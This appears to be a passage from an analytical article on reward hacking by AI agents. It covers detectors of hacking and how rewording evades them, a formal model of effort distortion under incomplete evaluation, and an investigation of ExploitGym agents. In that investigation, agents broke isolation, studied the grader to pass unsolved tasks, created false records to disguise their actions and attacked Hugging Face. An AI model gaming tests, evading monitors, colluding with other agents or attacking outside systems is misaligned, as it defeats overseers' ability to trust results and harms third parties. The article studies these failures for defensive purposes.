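In Terminal-Wrench's own tests, large language models judging similarly stripped transcripts scored 0.917, so the actions contain more evidence than the small model extracts. When Belenky and colleagues had another model rewrite the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral language, 7 escaped detection. In a sequence built to look honest, changing one token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877. An agent trained against such a detector would probably learn to evade it.

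The headline accuracy may also be partly due to how Terminal-Wrench made its data. It instructed the agents to hack, then used a language model to rewrite their messages to hide the instruction. The honest transcripts apparently kept their original wording, so the small model may partly be detecting the rewriting. All the transcripts came from three agent models, and Belenky and colleagues haven't tested others.

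Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain a hack, a detector as accurate as the full-transcript one catches 83 of them but also flags 495 runs without hacks, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. A detector that takes little compute is therefore most useful as a first filter, with a stronger model or a person reading what it flags. With several agents, someone also has to read their transcripts together, because each can look fine on its own. Each rover's transcript, for example, would show a competent trip to the more valuable site.

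### Predicting hacks from what the evaluation covers

A designer can also try to predict where agents will cut corners before running them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model in which an employee with several duties neglects those that the employer can't measure. In their version, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities that matter in its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. Let w be a quality's weight in the true objective and r its weight in the evaluation. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be how far the evaluation rather than the true objective drives the agent's behaviour. The distortion index is the weight the agent effectively gives a quality divided by its true weight:

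index of a measured quality = λ × r/w + (1 − λ)

index of an unmeasured quality = 1 − λ

Suppose a programming agent has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and security, which matter equally, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation measures only speed, with r = w = 1, and λ is 1/2. The index is 1 for speed and 1/2 for security, so the agent spends 8 units on speed and 2 on security. The best division is 5 and 5, which would give a total value of 4.47 instead of 4.24.

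Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is inevitable if the evaluation measures fewer qualities than matter, effort is limited, and the agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities. Their basic model also assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't affect the others. These simplifications are reasonable, but two of the paper's further claims don't follow from them.

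A measured quality with an index below 1 does not necessarily get too little effort. If r for speed falls to 0.8 in the example, speed's index is 0.9, but the agent still spends 7.6 units on speed because security's index is even lower. The index can rank equally important qualities, but 1 is not the dividing line between too much effort and too little.

The other claim is that hacking grows without bound as agents get more tools. The argument correctly counts one quality to check for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If two in five pairs interact, 10 tools produce 28 qualities and 100 tools produce 2,080. An evaluation that measures two qualities per tool covers 71% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. But lower coverage doesn't always mean a larger loss, and coverage can matter far less than how strongly the evaluation drives the agent (λ). With many equally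 important qualities and λ = 1/2, the loss is 5.7% of the best possible value when the evaluation covers a third of them, and only 0.5% when it covers a hundredth, because the agent then spends most of its effort in the right proportions. At λ = 0.99, covering a tenth of the qualities leads to a loss of 66%.

Wang and Huang do not test the index empirically, and they list controlled experiments as future work. They note that it fits two habits of language models, flattery and long-winded answers, but researchers already knew about both. To calculate the index, a designer would get w from experts, r by varying inputs to the reward model, and λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. An agent that can tell when it is being evaluated would distort the estimate of λ. The index also has the same value for every unmeasured quality, so it can't identify which one will cause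 the most trouble.

Wang and Huang also leave multi-agent systems to later work. Listing unmeasured qualities is still worth doing for these systems because it draws attention to interactions. For the rovers, the evaluation measures the value of each visit but not whether two visits overlap. A designer who wrote down one quality for each pair of agents would notice this omission.

### When agents work on the test itself

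Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will start trying to weaken the evaluation instead of only exploiting its gaps. Any test is vulnerable to this because a test score is itself a proxy. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

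Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the benchmark was scored, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. They continued because they assumed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the answers, though OpenAI ran no such check. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on the proxy they expected, which a designer can't learn by inspecting the scoring code.

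Some agents also ran experiments to give the others information, even though they were likely to fail their own tasks as a result. An equilibrium analysis in which each agent pursues only its own score would not have predicted this.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI found in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that works honestly on such a task scores nothing, so even a small chance of fooling the grader gives it a better expected score. Deliberately impossible tests therefore call for caution, because they reveal hacking partly by encouraging agents to look for ways to hack.

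OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A monitor that counted incidents without grading their severity would have shown no trend. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they had the instructions and software of OpenAI's released coding product. Testing models without those instructions and software can therefore exaggerate the danger of the finished product, though it may be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside that product.

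The investigators acknowledge several limits on their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the seven questions they would answer and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They couldn't run the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records that agents had created while testing ways to disguise their actions. The false records they found were small and obvious, but they might have missed a subtler one. The messages themselves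 support the broad account well, but the finer claims about motives are less certain.

The incident matters for any test that treats its runs as independent. If the correlation between any two results is only 0.05, the average of 1,200 runs is about as precise as the average of 20 independent runs, and adding more runs hardly improves it. The calculation that 63 runs per proxy are enough to detect a moderate difference in G would no longer hold. If agents testing one proxy can also pass information to agents testing another, the comparison between the proxies becomes unreliable.

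Shared discoveries can also change the measured result. Suppose an isolated agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a certain exploit. In a test of 1,200 isolated agents, about one would find it, and a designer might accept that rate. But there is a 70% chance that at least one of the 1,200 finds the exploit, and if the agents can communicate, all of them may then have it.

A designer therefore has to test the isolation as well as the agents. One way is to put a different harmless code word in each agent's environment and search the other agents' transcripts for it. The designer can also run the same tasks with one agent at a time and with many at once, since a difference in scores suggests that the agents are affecting one another. The designer needs to keep the records for both checks where the agents can't alter them. If the agents will be able to communicate after release, some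 of the tests should let them communicate and should include planted loopholes that one agent could find and share with the rest.
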